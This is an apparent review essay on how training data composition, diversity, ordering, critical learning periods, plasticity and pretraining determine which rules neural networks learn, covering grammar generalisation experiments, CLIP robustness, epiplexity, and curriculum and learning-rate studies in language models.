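Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues warn that an attempt to instil values in an AI system through its training data could fail even if the data specify the right behaviour perfectly, in the sense that nothing else has a lower loss. The intended behaviour may involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, and the system could instead learn a much simpler shortcut that complies with most of the examples. The same bias towards simplicity helps when the intended rule is the simple one. They describe an experiment by Carroll and colleagues (2025) in which small networks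 could either learn a general method for a regression problem or memorise the particular problems in the training data. The general method had the lower estimated $\lambda$, and the networks approached it first and only later moved to memorisation.

These results are about Bayesian learning, and it is a hypothesis that they carry over to gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that engineers use in practice. Gradient descent follows a single path through the possible settings and need not end up where most of the probability is. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues suggest that a network's preferences late in training resemble those of a Bayesian learner with more examples. Levine describes it as "a central open question" whether the theory predicts what gradient descent finds. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory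 as verified for Bayesian learning in small models and its connection to ordinary training as a conjecture.

The same paper offers some evidence for the link. It describes an agent trained to find cheese that lay in the top-left corner of a maze in about a third of training episodes and anywhere in the rest. During training, the agent's shortfall from the best score fell in steps while its estimated complexity rose in steps, as expected if it were replacing a simple strategy with a more complex and accurate one. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026), a mathematical study of noisy gradient descent, also refers to growing empirical evidence that training finds the solutions the theory favours. The formula seems a reasonable guide to why a network might learn a simple wrong rule, but not a way to calculate when it will, because an engineer who can describe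 two rules in English still has no straightforward way to work out the $\lambda$ of either.

### Two rules for one sentence

English grammar allows a cleaner test, because researchers can write every training sentence and know in advance which competing rules fit. For example, a learner could turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into a question by moving the first auxiliary (a helping verb such as "does" or "can") to the front, or by moving the main clause's auxiliary there. Both rules give "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?"

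Linguists call the first-auxiliary rule *linear*, because it depends only on the order of the words. The main-clause rule is *hierarchical*, because it depends on the sentence's syntax tree, the structure that records which clauses and phrases sit inside which others. A similar pair of rules exists for changing a sentence from the past to the present tense. The verb has to agree with a noun, which could be the nearest one before it (linear) or its actual subject (hierarchical). Only some sentences separate the rules:

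| Task | Original sentence | Linear rule | Hierarchical rule (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question formation | My unicorn who doesn't sing does move. | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? |
| Tense inflection | My zebra behind the peacocks smiled. | My zebra behind the peacocks smile. | My zebra behind the peacocks smiles. |

Early tests suggested that a network's design decided which rule it learned. In *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, Petty and Frank (2021) compared the transformer, the design behind most current language models, with older recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. They trained each type ten times on ambiguous examples, then tested it on sentences where the rules gave different answers. For question formation, they checked only whether the answer began with the right auxiliary. The median transformer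 chose it 0.03% of the time, with almost no variation between runs, while one type of recurrent network reached a median of 32.9%.

Transformers also followed the linear rule in tense inflection, in placing "not" in a sentence, and in working out whom "himself" refers to. Yet they scored highest of all the designs on ordinary held-out examples. Petty and Frank concluded that large transformers handle grammar well because of their massive training sets, not because their design favours grammatical structure. The study did not test which parts of a training set might be responsible.

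### Sentences that interrupt themselves

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small transformers from scratch on artificial English with a vocabulary of 72 items, using the same 50 random seeds for each version of the training data. Every training example of question formation and tense inflection fit both rules. With every version of the data, the networks reached 100% accuracy on new examples of the same kind. Only their answers to sentences for which the rules gave different answers showed which rule they had learned.

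For question formation, the training data also included a second task, repeating a sentence unchanged. Copying doesn't involve moving a verb, so the researchers could vary the copied sentences without revealing how to form a question. They compared two types of copied sentence. In a *right-branching* sentence, extra clauses come at the end, as in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait". In a *centre-embedded* sentence, a clause interrupts the main one, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move".

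None of the 50 networks learned the hierarchical rule for questions when they had no copying task or when they copied only right-branching sentences. When all the copied sentences were centre-embedded, the networks strongly favoured the hierarchical rule. The examples of question formation were the same in all three cases, so the choice of sentences to copy determined which rule the networks used to form questions.

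Qin and colleagues argue that the networks learned to predict every word of each example, including the original sentence. In a right-branching sentence, a verb usually comes just after its subject, so nearby words are enough to predict it. In a centre-embedded sentence, a clause of varying length separates the subject from its verb, and that clause can have its own subject and verb. A network that represents the tree can keep track of both subject-verb pairs more efficiently than one that relies on word order. It can then presumably use the same representation to form questions.

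If a network only had to form the ambiguous questions, moving the first auxiliary would probably be the simpler method. But it has to fit all of its training data, and using the tree may be the simpler way to do that. Ahuja and colleagues (2024) argued from a Bayesian analysis that transformers favour the hierarchical rule because it is the simpler account of English syntax. Qin and colleagues point out that this doesn't explain why networks often learn the rule late, or why in some runs they never learn it. They argue that the training data determine which rule a simplicity bias favours.

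The tense experiments gave similar results. Their main task could include centre-embedded sentences without revealing the answer, as long as the subject and the distracting noun were both singular or both plural. The researchers varied the share of these sentences from 5% to 95% while keeping the total number of examples fixed. At 5%, most networks did worse than chance on right-branching test sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are here", and about as well as chance on centre-embedded ones. As the share rose to 50%, most networks came to succeed on both types, so the rule they had learned also worked on sentences without an interrupting clause.

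The training data alone may not explain why Petty and Frank's transformers learned the linear rule, since their training set also included a copying task with clauses that interrupted the main sentence. Their networks were smaller, and they learned to map one sentence to another instead of predicting a whole text word by word. Ahuja and colleagues found that transformers generalised hierarchically only with the word-prediction objective.

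Training time matters too. Petty and Frank stopped training early, and Murty and colleagues (2023) attributed the linear result to insufficient training. When Qin and colleagues trained networks on the original question data, every network strictly followed the linear rule when its training loss levelled off, and many moved towards the hierarchical rule only later. The data therefore made it possible to learn the hierarchical rule, but the objective and the length of training affected whether a network did so.

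### Variety and the unstable middle

Some networks never settled on either rule. Qin and colleagues measured each network's accuracy on the separating sentences every 2,000 training steps and averaged the change between consecutive measurements. In some runs, this accuracy leveled off, but in others it kept swinging widely until training ended, while accuracy on familiar examples stayed perfect.

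On question formation, every stable run finished at either 100% or 0%, so it applied one of the two rules throughout. Unstable runs finished in between. Training was most often unstable when the copied sentences were a substantial mixture of the two types. Even then, some seeds settled on one rule and some on the other. Ahuja and colleagues had shown that the two rules can coexist and compete inside one network.

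Small changes to a mixture could have large effects. Replacing 1% of the centre-embedded sentences with right-branching ones made networks much less likely to generalise hierarchically. A mixture of 99% right-branching and 1% centre-embedded sentences consistently produced the linear rule. When the remaining 1% was also replaced, accuracy went to about 25%, roughly the level of random guessing, so the networks were no longer following either rule.

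This seems to be because right-branching sentences alone are too similar. To test this, Qin and colleagues measured the *diversity* of a training set by counting its distinct syntax trees. "My unicorn loves her rabbit" and "Your zebra eats some apples" share no words but have the same tree, so they count as one. The researchers kept the number of copied sentences at 50,000, made all of them centre-embedded, and varied only the number of trees.

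| Distinct trees in the copied sentences | Result on sentences that separate the rules |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | stable, but no general rule |
| 5 to 20 | unstable, with different results for different seeds |
| 50 or more | stable, with the hierarchical rule |

With few trees, the networks memorised patterns. In one test, all the copied sentences shared the same tree, and the networks applied the hierarchical rule to test sentences with that tree or a similar one but guessed on sentences with very different trees. When the set of copied sentences included five different trees, similarity to a training sentence no longer predicted success, which suggests that the networks had started to extend the rule to new structures.

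The same three regimes appeared with data that favoured the linear rule. Right-branching sentences allow little variety in structure, so the researchers kept the mixture at 99% right-branching and 1% centre-embedded sentences and varied the trees in the 1%. More variety there made networks commit to the linear rule more reliably. Diversity pushed networks from memorising towards learning a general rule, while the more common sentence type largely determined which rule they learned. On this evidence, an engineer who adds varied examples to improve generalisation could make a network learn the wrong rule more consistently.

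*Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) suggests that the kind of variety matters as well. The researchers used COGS, which tests whether a network can work out the meaning of sentences with new structures. They made the noun phrases in the training data more diverse by adding adjectives, relative clauses and plurals. They also added seven verb tenses, which did not change the noun phrases. Average accuracy rose from 69.3% to 73.3% with the extra tenses, a gain of less than half the standard deviation across 12 seeds.

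### Larger networks

These experiments used tiny networks and artificial sentences, and Qin and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to larger models or to training on many tasks at once. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, a follow-up by Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), partly addresses this concern. It repeated the question experiment with 80 seeds per setting and varied the number of layers in the network. With 90% of the copied sentences favouring the hierarchical rule, three-layer networks clustered around 70% accuracy on the separating sentences, and few applied either rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0%.

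The larger networks were therefore more consistent in applying a rule, but different seeds still produced different rules. Changing the data changed how likely a network was to learn each rule. When only 10% of the copied sentences favoured the hierarchical rule, some seeds scored 0% and others between 80% and 100%. Even when all the copied sentences favoured it, a few networks learned the linear rule, which Zhao and colleagues think may be due to a lack of diversity. Hardly any individual network was partly right, although an average over seeds would make that look typical.

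Zhao and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real language model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Training such a model from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so they made 80 copies, replaced the last layers of each with different random weights, and trained the copies further on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies of the half-billion-weight model failed even to answer in the right format. At 10%, the copies split into one group that failed and one that succeeded. Above 20%, all of them performed at about the level of random guessing or better. A model three times larger reached that level with 10%.

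This experiment is only indirect evidence about rules in large models, because it tested whether a model acquired a skill rather than which of two rules it adopted, and because the copies shared most of their weights. But it shows that the proportions of the training data can change the probability of an outcome well before they make that outcome certain.

### When more sources make a model less robust

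Even if diversity helps, experiments with image models in 2022 gave a reason for caution about combining as many sources of data as possible. They used CLIP, OpenAI's method of training a model to match pictures with captions, which had produced unusually good accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) examined possible causes. It ruled out the size of the training set, the use of captions and the form of the loss, and found that the choice of training distribution explained most of the effect.

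Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) then compared six sources of captioned pictures in *Quality Not Quantity*, including Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit and the stock-photo site Shutterstock. They tested the models on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and on four collections that show the same kinds of object in other ways. To separate robustness from general skill, they measured each model's accuracy on these four collections relative to its accuracy on ImageNet. No source was best on all four. For example, Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, while Reddit worked best for objects in unusual positions and settings.

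Models trained on a mix of two sources were less robust than models trained on the better source alone. When the mix was 7.5 million pictures from Flickr and 7.5 million from LAION, a collection taken from web pages across the internet, robustness fell between that of models trained on 15 million pictures from either source. Using all 30 million pictures gave the same pattern, so the mixed models weren't less robust simply because they had fewer pictures from the better source. As the proportions changed, robustness moved smoothly from one source's level to the other's.

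This result may not conflict with the grammar experiments, because Nguyen and colleagues counted websites and Qin and colleagues counted sentence structures. A second website doesn't necessarily add any structure that helps with a particular test. A mixture can also be a sensible compromise for an engineer who doesn't know which unfamiliar images a model will be given, since it was more robust than the weaker source on each test. The measure holds ordinary accuracy fixed, so a larger mixed dataset could still produce a more accurate model overall. The experiments are small and old by current standards, but they are evidence against the assumption that adding a source can only help.

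### Measuring the structure in data

Counting syntax trees works for artificial sentences, but web text has no comparable unit. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) propose a more general measure in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. *Epiplexity* is the amount of structure that a learner with a fixed computing budget can extract from a dataset. Its definition uses the shortest description of the data that consists of a program that predicts the data within the budget and the information needed to correct its predictions. Epiplexity is the length of the program, and the corrections represent what looks random to that learner.

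Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from an ordinary training run. The simpler of their two methods adds up how much the loss on each piece of data exceeds the loss that the finished model would have on it:

$$\text{epiplexity} \approx \sum_i \left(\text{loss on piece } i \text{ when first seen} - \text{final model's loss on piece } i\right)$$

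The shortcut measures the area between the training loss curve and its final level. Random noise scores close to zero because the loss never falls. A repeated phrase also scores low because the loss falls to its final level at once. Data score highly when the loss keeps falling for a long time. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the shortcut is a heuristic, but it usually ranked datasets in a similar order to their slower, more rigorous method.

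In one of their experiments, they trained models on the same chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final board position and the other with the board first. A model given the board first has to infer which moves could have led to it, and this format had higher epiplexity. After fine-tuning, the models trained on it were equally good at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead. The harder prediction task had apparently forced them to learn more about board positions, much as centre-embedded sentences forced the grammar networks to keep track of subjects and verbs.

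Finzi and colleagues also found more epiplexity in text than in the same number of tokens of chess or small images. More than 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable detail, such as exact pixel values. They suggest that text's higher epiplexity helps explain why training on text transfers to so many other tasks. That is plausible, but text and images differ in many other ways.

Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more directly in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They trained separate models with 124 million weights on five parts of the Pile, a public text collection: web pages, Wikipedia, scientific papers from two archives, and computer code. Models trained on parts with higher epiplexity tended to do better on seven tests of language and reasoning, with a correlation of 0.88.

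That correlation rests on only five points. Its p-value is 0.05, and a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about zero to 0.99. The five parts also differ in subject and style, so a part might do well because it resembles the tests, regardless of how much structure it contains.

Su and colleagues then built EpiSelect, which keeps adjusting the proportions of the training data to favour the sources expected to add the most epiplexity. They applied it to 30 sources in a newer collection, the Common Pile, and compared it with ADO, an existing selection method. The table shows average accuracy on ten tests.

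| Average accuracy (%) | 124 million weights | 1.3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 38.7 | 42.2 |
| ADO | 39.4 | 42.8 |
| EpiSelect | 39.5 | 43.3 |

EpiSelect tied with ADO for the smaller model and beat it by half a point for the larger one. The scores varied by 0.1 to 0.5 points across three seeds, so the gain over no selection looks real but small. It is unknown whether the gain would persist in models hundreds of times larger.

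The team had moved to the Common Pile because, on the original Pile, training on web pages alone worked better than using ADO to choose among all the sources. As with the image models, a mixture had done worse than one well-chosen source. But the web pages cover many subjects and styles, so this single source may have been more varied than some mixtures.

Su and colleagues also tried to create useful data from scratch. They rewarded one copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, for writing text that raised the epiplexity of another copy's training data. After further training on that text, the second copy averaged 76.7 on a set of language tests, up from 73.9. Training on text from an ordinary copy of GPT-2 instead raised the score to 76.0. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on generated text of some kind, and the remaining difference was small compared with the variation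 between seeds.

Even a perfect measure of epiplexity would not tell us which rule a model learns. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a model extracts, whether or not that structure is relevant to a later task. The CoinRun levels might well have high epiplexity, even though the agent trained on them ran past the coin.

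## What early training fixes and what later training can change

Two networks trained on the same examples in different orders can end up different. "Early" training can mean the first steps of a single run, where the question is whether a network recovers from a poor start once its data improve. It can also mean the first of several stages, such as pretraining before fine-tuning, where the question is what a new kind of training can add to a finished model. The first question is easier to study because some of the networks involved are simple enough to analyse with a few equations.

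### Blurred photographs

A *critical period* is an early phase of learning in which missing or distorted input does damage that later input does not fully repair. Biologists have found such periods in many animals and usually attribute them to chemical changes in the brain as it ages. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, found similar periods in artificial neural networks, which have no such chemistry.

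Researchers trained a network to recognise objects in CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs 32 pixels on each side. At first, they shrank every image to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarged it again, which destroyed the fine detail. They then trained the network on sharp images for 160 more epochs (passes through the data), the same number that a comparison network received in total using only sharp images. If the blur lasted longer than about 40 to 60 epochs, the network never matched the comparison network's accuracy. At worst, it made about three times as many errors, despite having trained for longer.

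To find out when blur does the most harm, the researchers moved a 40-epoch window of blurred images through training. The damage peaked around epoch 30, when accuracy would normally be rising fast. Blur late in training did little or no harm. The type of distortion also mattered:

| Temporary change to the training data | Lasting loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Blurred images | large |
| Random noise instead of images | smaller |
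| Upside-down images | almost none |
| Labels swapped between classes | almost none |

Noise did less damage than blur, which is surprising because it removes even more information. Achille and colleagues suggest that the network learns nothing about photographs from noise, but learns from blurred photographs that fine detail does not exist. An upside-down photograph has much the same edges and textures as an upright one, so most of what the network learns from it remains useful.

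Smaller weight adjustments late in training do not fully explain why sharp images have less effect when they arrive late. Engineers usually shrink the *learning rate*, which sets the size of each adjustment, as training goes on. But when the researchers kept it constant, the critical period remained, although it lasted longer. It also appeared in other network designs and grew more pronounced as the researchers added layers.

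Achille and colleagues then looked for a change inside the network that could account for the effect. After a small change $\delta w$ in the weights, the network's output probabilities shift by an amount roughly proportional to

$$\delta w \cdot F\,\delta w$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. Large values in $F$ mean that the outputs depend heavily on the exact weights, and the researchers treat this as a measure of how much information about the training data the weights contain. The full matrix is too large to compute, so they tracked the sum of its diagonal. It rose steeply early in training and then fell, even while accuracy was still slowly improving. The network's sensitivity to blur followed nearly the same curve.

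In a network trained on sharp images, the most important connections were in the middle layers. Training on blurred images shifted importance to the top layer. If the blur was removed early, the middle layers regained their importance, but if it was removed after a long period, the balance between layers barely changed. These findings don't explain why the balance became hard to change.

### Why an early lead lasts

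Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, offer an explanation based on much simpler networks. In a deep linear network, each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix, so the whole network can compute only what a single layer could. Training is still complicated, because the adjustment to each layer depends on the strength of the others. These networks have no units that can switch off permanently, and the researchers kept the learning rate constant, so neither inactive units nor a changing learning rate can cause a critical period in them.

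Suppose that a network has two separate pathways from input to output, like two eyes, and that both can learn the same feature. Pathway A contributes an amount $a$, pathway B contributes $b$, and the correct total is $s$. If each pathway has $D$ equally strong layers, the equations in the paper reduce to

$$\frac{da}{dt} = D\,a^{\,2-2/D}\,(s - a - b), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = D\,b^{\,2-2/D}\,(s - a - b)$$

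The term in brackets is the remaining error, which is the same for both pathways. The factor in front of it depends on how much a pathway already contributes. With one layer, the exponent is 0, so both pathways grow at the same speed regardless of their size. With two layers, the exponent is 1, so each pathway grows in proportion to its size and the ratio between them stays fixed. With three or more, the larger pathway grows faster even relative to its size, so the ratio of the larger to the smaller increases. Learning stops when the contributions add up to $s$, however unequal they are.

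For example, let $s$ be 10 and let both pathways start at 0.01. Without interference, each ends at 5. Now block pathway B until A has reached 1, and then let both learn:

| Layers in each pathway | Final contribution of A | Final contribution of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 9.90 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 9.99 | 0.01 |

Blocking B after both have reached 5 changes nothing, because no error remains for either pathway to reduce.

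Kleinman and colleagues saw the same pattern in a network with four layers in each pathway. When they blocked one pathway for the first 150 epochs, the other learned every feature. Blocking it midway through training affected only the weaker features, which the network had not learned yet, and blocking it late had a negligible effect.

In another run, they also permanently disabled one feature in the open pathway. Once they unblocked the other pathway, it learned only that feature. It could therefore still learn, but it didn't learn the remaining features because the open pathway had already reduced their error to zero. Something similar may have happened to the CoinRun agent, since going right earned the full reward in training and left little pressure to learn about the coin.

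### What later data can repair

The two-pathway network produces the same outputs whichever pathway dominates, so competition alone does not explain why blurred images reduced accuracy. Kleinman and colleagues therefore used a task that has correct answers outside the training data, filling in a 100-by-100 grid of numbers from 2,000 known entries. Many grids fit those entries, but a deep linear network that starts from small weights tends to produce one of low *rank*, meaning a sum of a few simple patterns. Each pattern is a single row of numbers repeated with different multipliers.

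This preference is useful when the true grid has low rank. On a grid of rank 5, the average squared error was 0.795 with one layer, 0.053 with two and 0.0001 with three. But when the researchers first trained the deeper networks on a different grid of rank 10, the errors on the rank-5 grid rose, and the three-layer network's error rose most. A short first phase did little harm, because the network had not yet learned many of the first grid's patterns. After a long first phase, the network reused old patterns to fit the new entries and never found the simpler solution. Training first on a grid of rank 2 did no harm.

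With 3,000 or 4,000 known entries instead of 2,000, training on the first grid did not affect the result, no matter how long it lasted. This suggests that early training determines which rule the network learns when the later data are consistent with several, but that enough later data can override this effect. Early training therefore acts somewhat like an inductive bias learned from data.

It is less clear whether more data would also have helped the networks trained on blurred photographs recover. Achille and colleagues write that no amount of additional training overcomes the deficit, but their additional training reused the same photographs. They did not test a much larger set of sharp photographs.

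Early training can also have lasting effects that do no harm. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) mimicked the experience of children adopted abroad by training speech recognition models on one language and then abruptly switching them to another, using French, German and English. After 4,000 updates on French, a model that had started with German recognised German no better than when the researchers gave it scrambled audio. By the end of training, it was 93.6% accurate at predicting French word pieces, compared with 93.7% for a model trained only on French for the same total number of updates.

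Models retained some trace of the first language, relearning it 14% faster than models without the early exposure. Much of this advantage came from their lowest layers. The trace was strongest after a moderate amount of early training and tended to weaken slightly with more. The three languages are closely related, so a switch between more distant ones might be harder. The contrast with blur still makes sense, because German recordings contain the same kinds of fine acoustic detail as French ones, so the lowest layers can learn features that serve both languages.

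### Easy features take up more room

A network can also represent one feature more strongly than another even when it has learned both equally accurately. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) gave small networks 32 binary inputs and trained them to report two unrelated features. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks reported both perfectly on held-out examples.

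The researchers then measured how much of the variation in the network's internal activity each feature explained. The easy feature explained far more than the hard one. Its share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was improving fastest on the hard feature.

Part of the reason could be that the network learns the easy feature first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature to completion before introducing the easy one, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. They suspected that their measure missed part of how the network encodes the hard feature, because a network can compute it through many different intermediate steps. When they counted every pattern of the four relevant inputs, the gap vanished for networks that learned the hard feature first but remained large for those that learned both features together. So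 both the order of learning and the variety of possible encodings seem to contribute to the gap.

The bias appeared in several network designs, including transformers, though Lampinen and colleagues warn that some combinations of task and design shrink or reverse it. It did not affect how well the networks performed their task, but it could matter if further training builds on what a network already represents most strongly.

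### Loss of plasticity

In the two-pathway experiment, the blocked pathway could still learn. Other networks gradually become worse at learning anything new, a problem called *loss of plasticity*. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), the preprint of a paper that Dohare and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, shows this happening to networks trained with standard methods on thousands of image classification tasks in a row. The paper's remedy, continual backpropagation, repeatedly resets some of the network's units to fresh starting values during ordinary training.

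Loss of plasticity and critical periods can occur separately, though they are easy to confuse. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that deep linear networks do not lose plasticity. Kleinman and colleagues found critical periods in such networks, so loss of plasticity cannot be the only cause of critical periods.

A network's size may affect how much a bad start harms it. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) trained networks on images of digits, clothes or Japanese characters. For the first 30,000 updates, some networks had random labels and the comparison networks had correct ones. Both groups then had the same second phase of 120,000 updates, three quarters of them with correct labels.

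Narrow networks trained first on random labels ended up clearly less accurate than the comparison networks, but for wide networks the gap almost disappeared. The narrow networks had largely forgotten the random labels by the end, so remembering them does not explain the gap. Harwani and Zheng found that narrow networks had more overlap between the units most active on the random-label task and those most active on the real task. They suggest that a wide network can use fresh units for a new task, while a narrow one has to repurpose old ones. They measured this overlap without changing it, so the finding supports their explanation but does not prove it.

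Engineers can influence plasticity through settings unrelated to the data. One is weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* that stronger weight decay in pretraining led to larger gains from fine-tuning, so some models that were worse after pretraining were better after fine-tuning. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports that models with one and eight billion weights did better after fine-tuning if their learning rate had stayed constant in pretraining. Judging a pretrained model by its loss alone may therefore favour one that is less able to change.

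### Sorting the text for a language model

If language models had strong critical periods, the order of their training text should greatly affect the finished model. The evidence so far suggests a modest effect, clearest in small models. Most of that evidence comes from studies of *curriculum learning*, in which training examples run from easy to hard.

In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining: An Analysis of Learning Dynamics*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained Pythia models, an open family built for research, on 300 billion tokens. They compared random order with three ways of sorting the same passages: by the age at which people usually learn the words, by how common the words are, and by the variety of verbs. In their smallest models, they took 14 measurements of the weights at regular intervals and used a statistical model to divide training into five phases. Every order produced the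 same sequence of phases, and the orders differed mainly in how long each phase lasted.

In models with up to 160 million weights trained on data in random order, the output layer degenerated late in training and the loss began to rise again. Sorting the data largely prevented this. The differences narrowed at 410 million weights, and the runs with a billion weights gave no good evidence of a lasting advantage for sorting.

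The order of the training data affected some skills even though it brought no general improvement. Sorting by verb variety raised accuracy on one kind of question by about nine percentage points on average, though not in the 410-million-weight model. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at most three" by about fourteen points. When Elgaar and Amiri reversed the verb-variety order in a small model, most of its advantage disappeared. But sorting also changed when each source appeared. The word-frequency order, for example, put much of the computer code early and many ordinary web pages late. The effects may therefore come from the topics as much as from the difficulty.

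Researchers sometimes call the period between about 10,000 and 100,000 training steps a language model's "critical learning phase". *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) explains that the term refers to when most of the improvement on tests occurs. It does not mean that later text cannot repair what was missing.

Other work is more favourable to sorting. Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Random Sampling*, trained more than 200 models, most of them with half a billion weights. In their better settings, models that started with easy text needed 18% to 45% fewer steps to match the best score of randomly ordered training. They usually lost much of this lead by the end of training. When the researchers used sorted text for the first 10 billion tokens and random text for the next 10 billion, the final score was up to 3.5% higher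 than with random text throughout. They got that figure by continuing from the sorted run's best-scoring checkpoint, while continuing from its last checkpoint gave 2.6%.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the easy text was simply better text. They took the sorted data that the model had seen before reaching its best score, shuffled it and trained a new model on it. This model beat the one trained on a random sample but did worse than the one trained in sorted order. Some of the apparent benefit of sorting therefore came from which text was selected, rather than from its order.

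The effect of data order is harder to interpret when models see the same data repeatedly. In *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data*, Schoenegger, Thoma and colleagues (2025) trained small models for the equivalent of ten passes over 10 million words. They sorted the documents by how much each one helped an earlier model predict the others. The gains over random order reached more than 10 percentage points for one type of model and 4 for the other. But neither sorting direction, from least to most helpful or the reverse, was consistently better, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models benefit from starting with easy material.

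Models generally did better when every pass covered the whole dataset than when training moved on from early documents and never returned to them. This suggests that revisiting material matters more than when it first appears. The study trained only one model for each combination of data order, dataset and model type, so some of the differences may be due to the random seed.

The order of training data can also affect what a model does beyond that data. In *What Kind of Language is Easy to Language-Model Under Curriculum Learning?*, El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2026) trained small models on 96 artificial languages with different word orders. The models received sentences of three to eight words, either shuffled or from short to long with a few earlier sentences mixed into each stage. Training from short to long made recurrent networks called LSTMs better at predicting sentences of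 11 to 20 words, but worse at predicting sentences of the lengths used in training. The schedule also affected which word orders were easiest for the models to learn, more than changing the random seed did, so an apparent inductive bias can depend partly on the order of the data.

Harwani and Zheng make the strongest claim about early text in larger models. They trained models with up to a billion weights, starting some on English and others on code, mathematics, German or Finnish. In the second half of training, every model got three parts English to one part of the other material. At every size, the models that started on something other than English ended with a higher loss on English.

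But English made up 87.5% of the training for the models that started with it, compared with 37.5% for the others. The largest models trained on only about 1.4 bytes of text per weight, so more English would probably still have helped them at any point. As a remedy, the researchers propose replacing 30% of the training batches with samples of English throughout, but this also raises the share of English to about 56%. It lowered the loss on English and the combined loss on both kinds of text, but the improvement may come from the proportions as well as the timing. A cleaner test would keep the amount of each kind of text fixed and change only when it appears.

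### The learning rate and the best place for good data

Such experiments show that the best order of training data depends on the learning rate. Lowering the rate towards the end of training reduces the random effect of individual batches, but the model also learns less from them.

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, sorted 30 billion tokens from low to high quality. They reduced the learning rate, which scales each adjustment to the weights, from 0.003 to 0.00001, so the best text arrived when the model could learn least from it. Sorted order clearly beat random order when the learning rate stayed constant, but the advantage shrank the more sharply they reduced the rate.

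In their best method, they stopped lowering the learning rate at about a third of its peak and averaged the weights from several late checkpoints to reduce randomness. This improved average test scores by 1.64% over training on randomly ordered data with the usual schedule. Zhang and colleagues kept their learning rate fixed, which may be one reason they found gains from sorting when others had not.

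*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) tested this on midtraining with more than 250 runs. In the main setting, a model with 630 million weights trained on 200 billion tokens of web text, then on another 21 billion tokens that included a fixed amount of mathematical text. The mathematical text could all come at the end or start earlier, mixed with web text.

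Introducing the mathematics earlier gave a lower final loss on it when the learning rate fell throughout this second period, but saving it all for the end was better when the rate stayed constant. Starting earlier means larger adjustments, but it also gives other text more time to weaken what the model has learned. The learning rate determines which effect is stronger. The best results came from keeping the rate high well after the mathematics began and reducing it only over the last 10% to 40% of the period that contained mathematics. These results are a reason to question the common practice of saving the best data for a midtraining stage in which the learning rate is already falling.

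The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar interaction. Adding more carefully chosen text in the last tenth of training helped when the learning rate had stayed high until then, but made scores slightly worse when the rate had been falling gradually all along.

A model does not always retain its most recent examples best. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) tests a finished model on the batches from each point of its own training. When the learning rate had dropped in steps, the loss was sometimes lowest on batches from well before the end. The researchers then trained new models with the same high-quality text in different tenths of the run, and the text helped most where this loss had been lowest. They could predict the curve of loss across the run from the training settings, and used it to decide where to place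 data when training a model with 3.9 billion weights on 900 billion tokens.

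## How pretrained representations limit what fine-tuning teaches

Fine-tuning adjusts a pretrained model's weights, usually on far fewer examples than pretraining used. The model already has a *representation* of each input, the pattern of internal activity that encodes it, and reusing this representation is often the quickest way to fit new examples. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) lists earlier studies in which fine-tuning slightly modified an existing ability, strengthened a mechanism that pretraining had built, or repurposed a direction already present in the model's activity.

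### The price of a new feature

A simple network helps explain why fine-tuning favors reusing pretrained features. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that multiply each input feature by a hidden weight and then by an output weight, and add up the results. The product of the two weights is the feature's coefficient. An output weight changes at a speed proportional to its hidden weight, so the coefficient of a feature with a tiny hidden weight barely changes at first, much like the weaker pathway in the two-pathway network. Pretraining leaves large hidden weights on the features it used and small ones on the rest.

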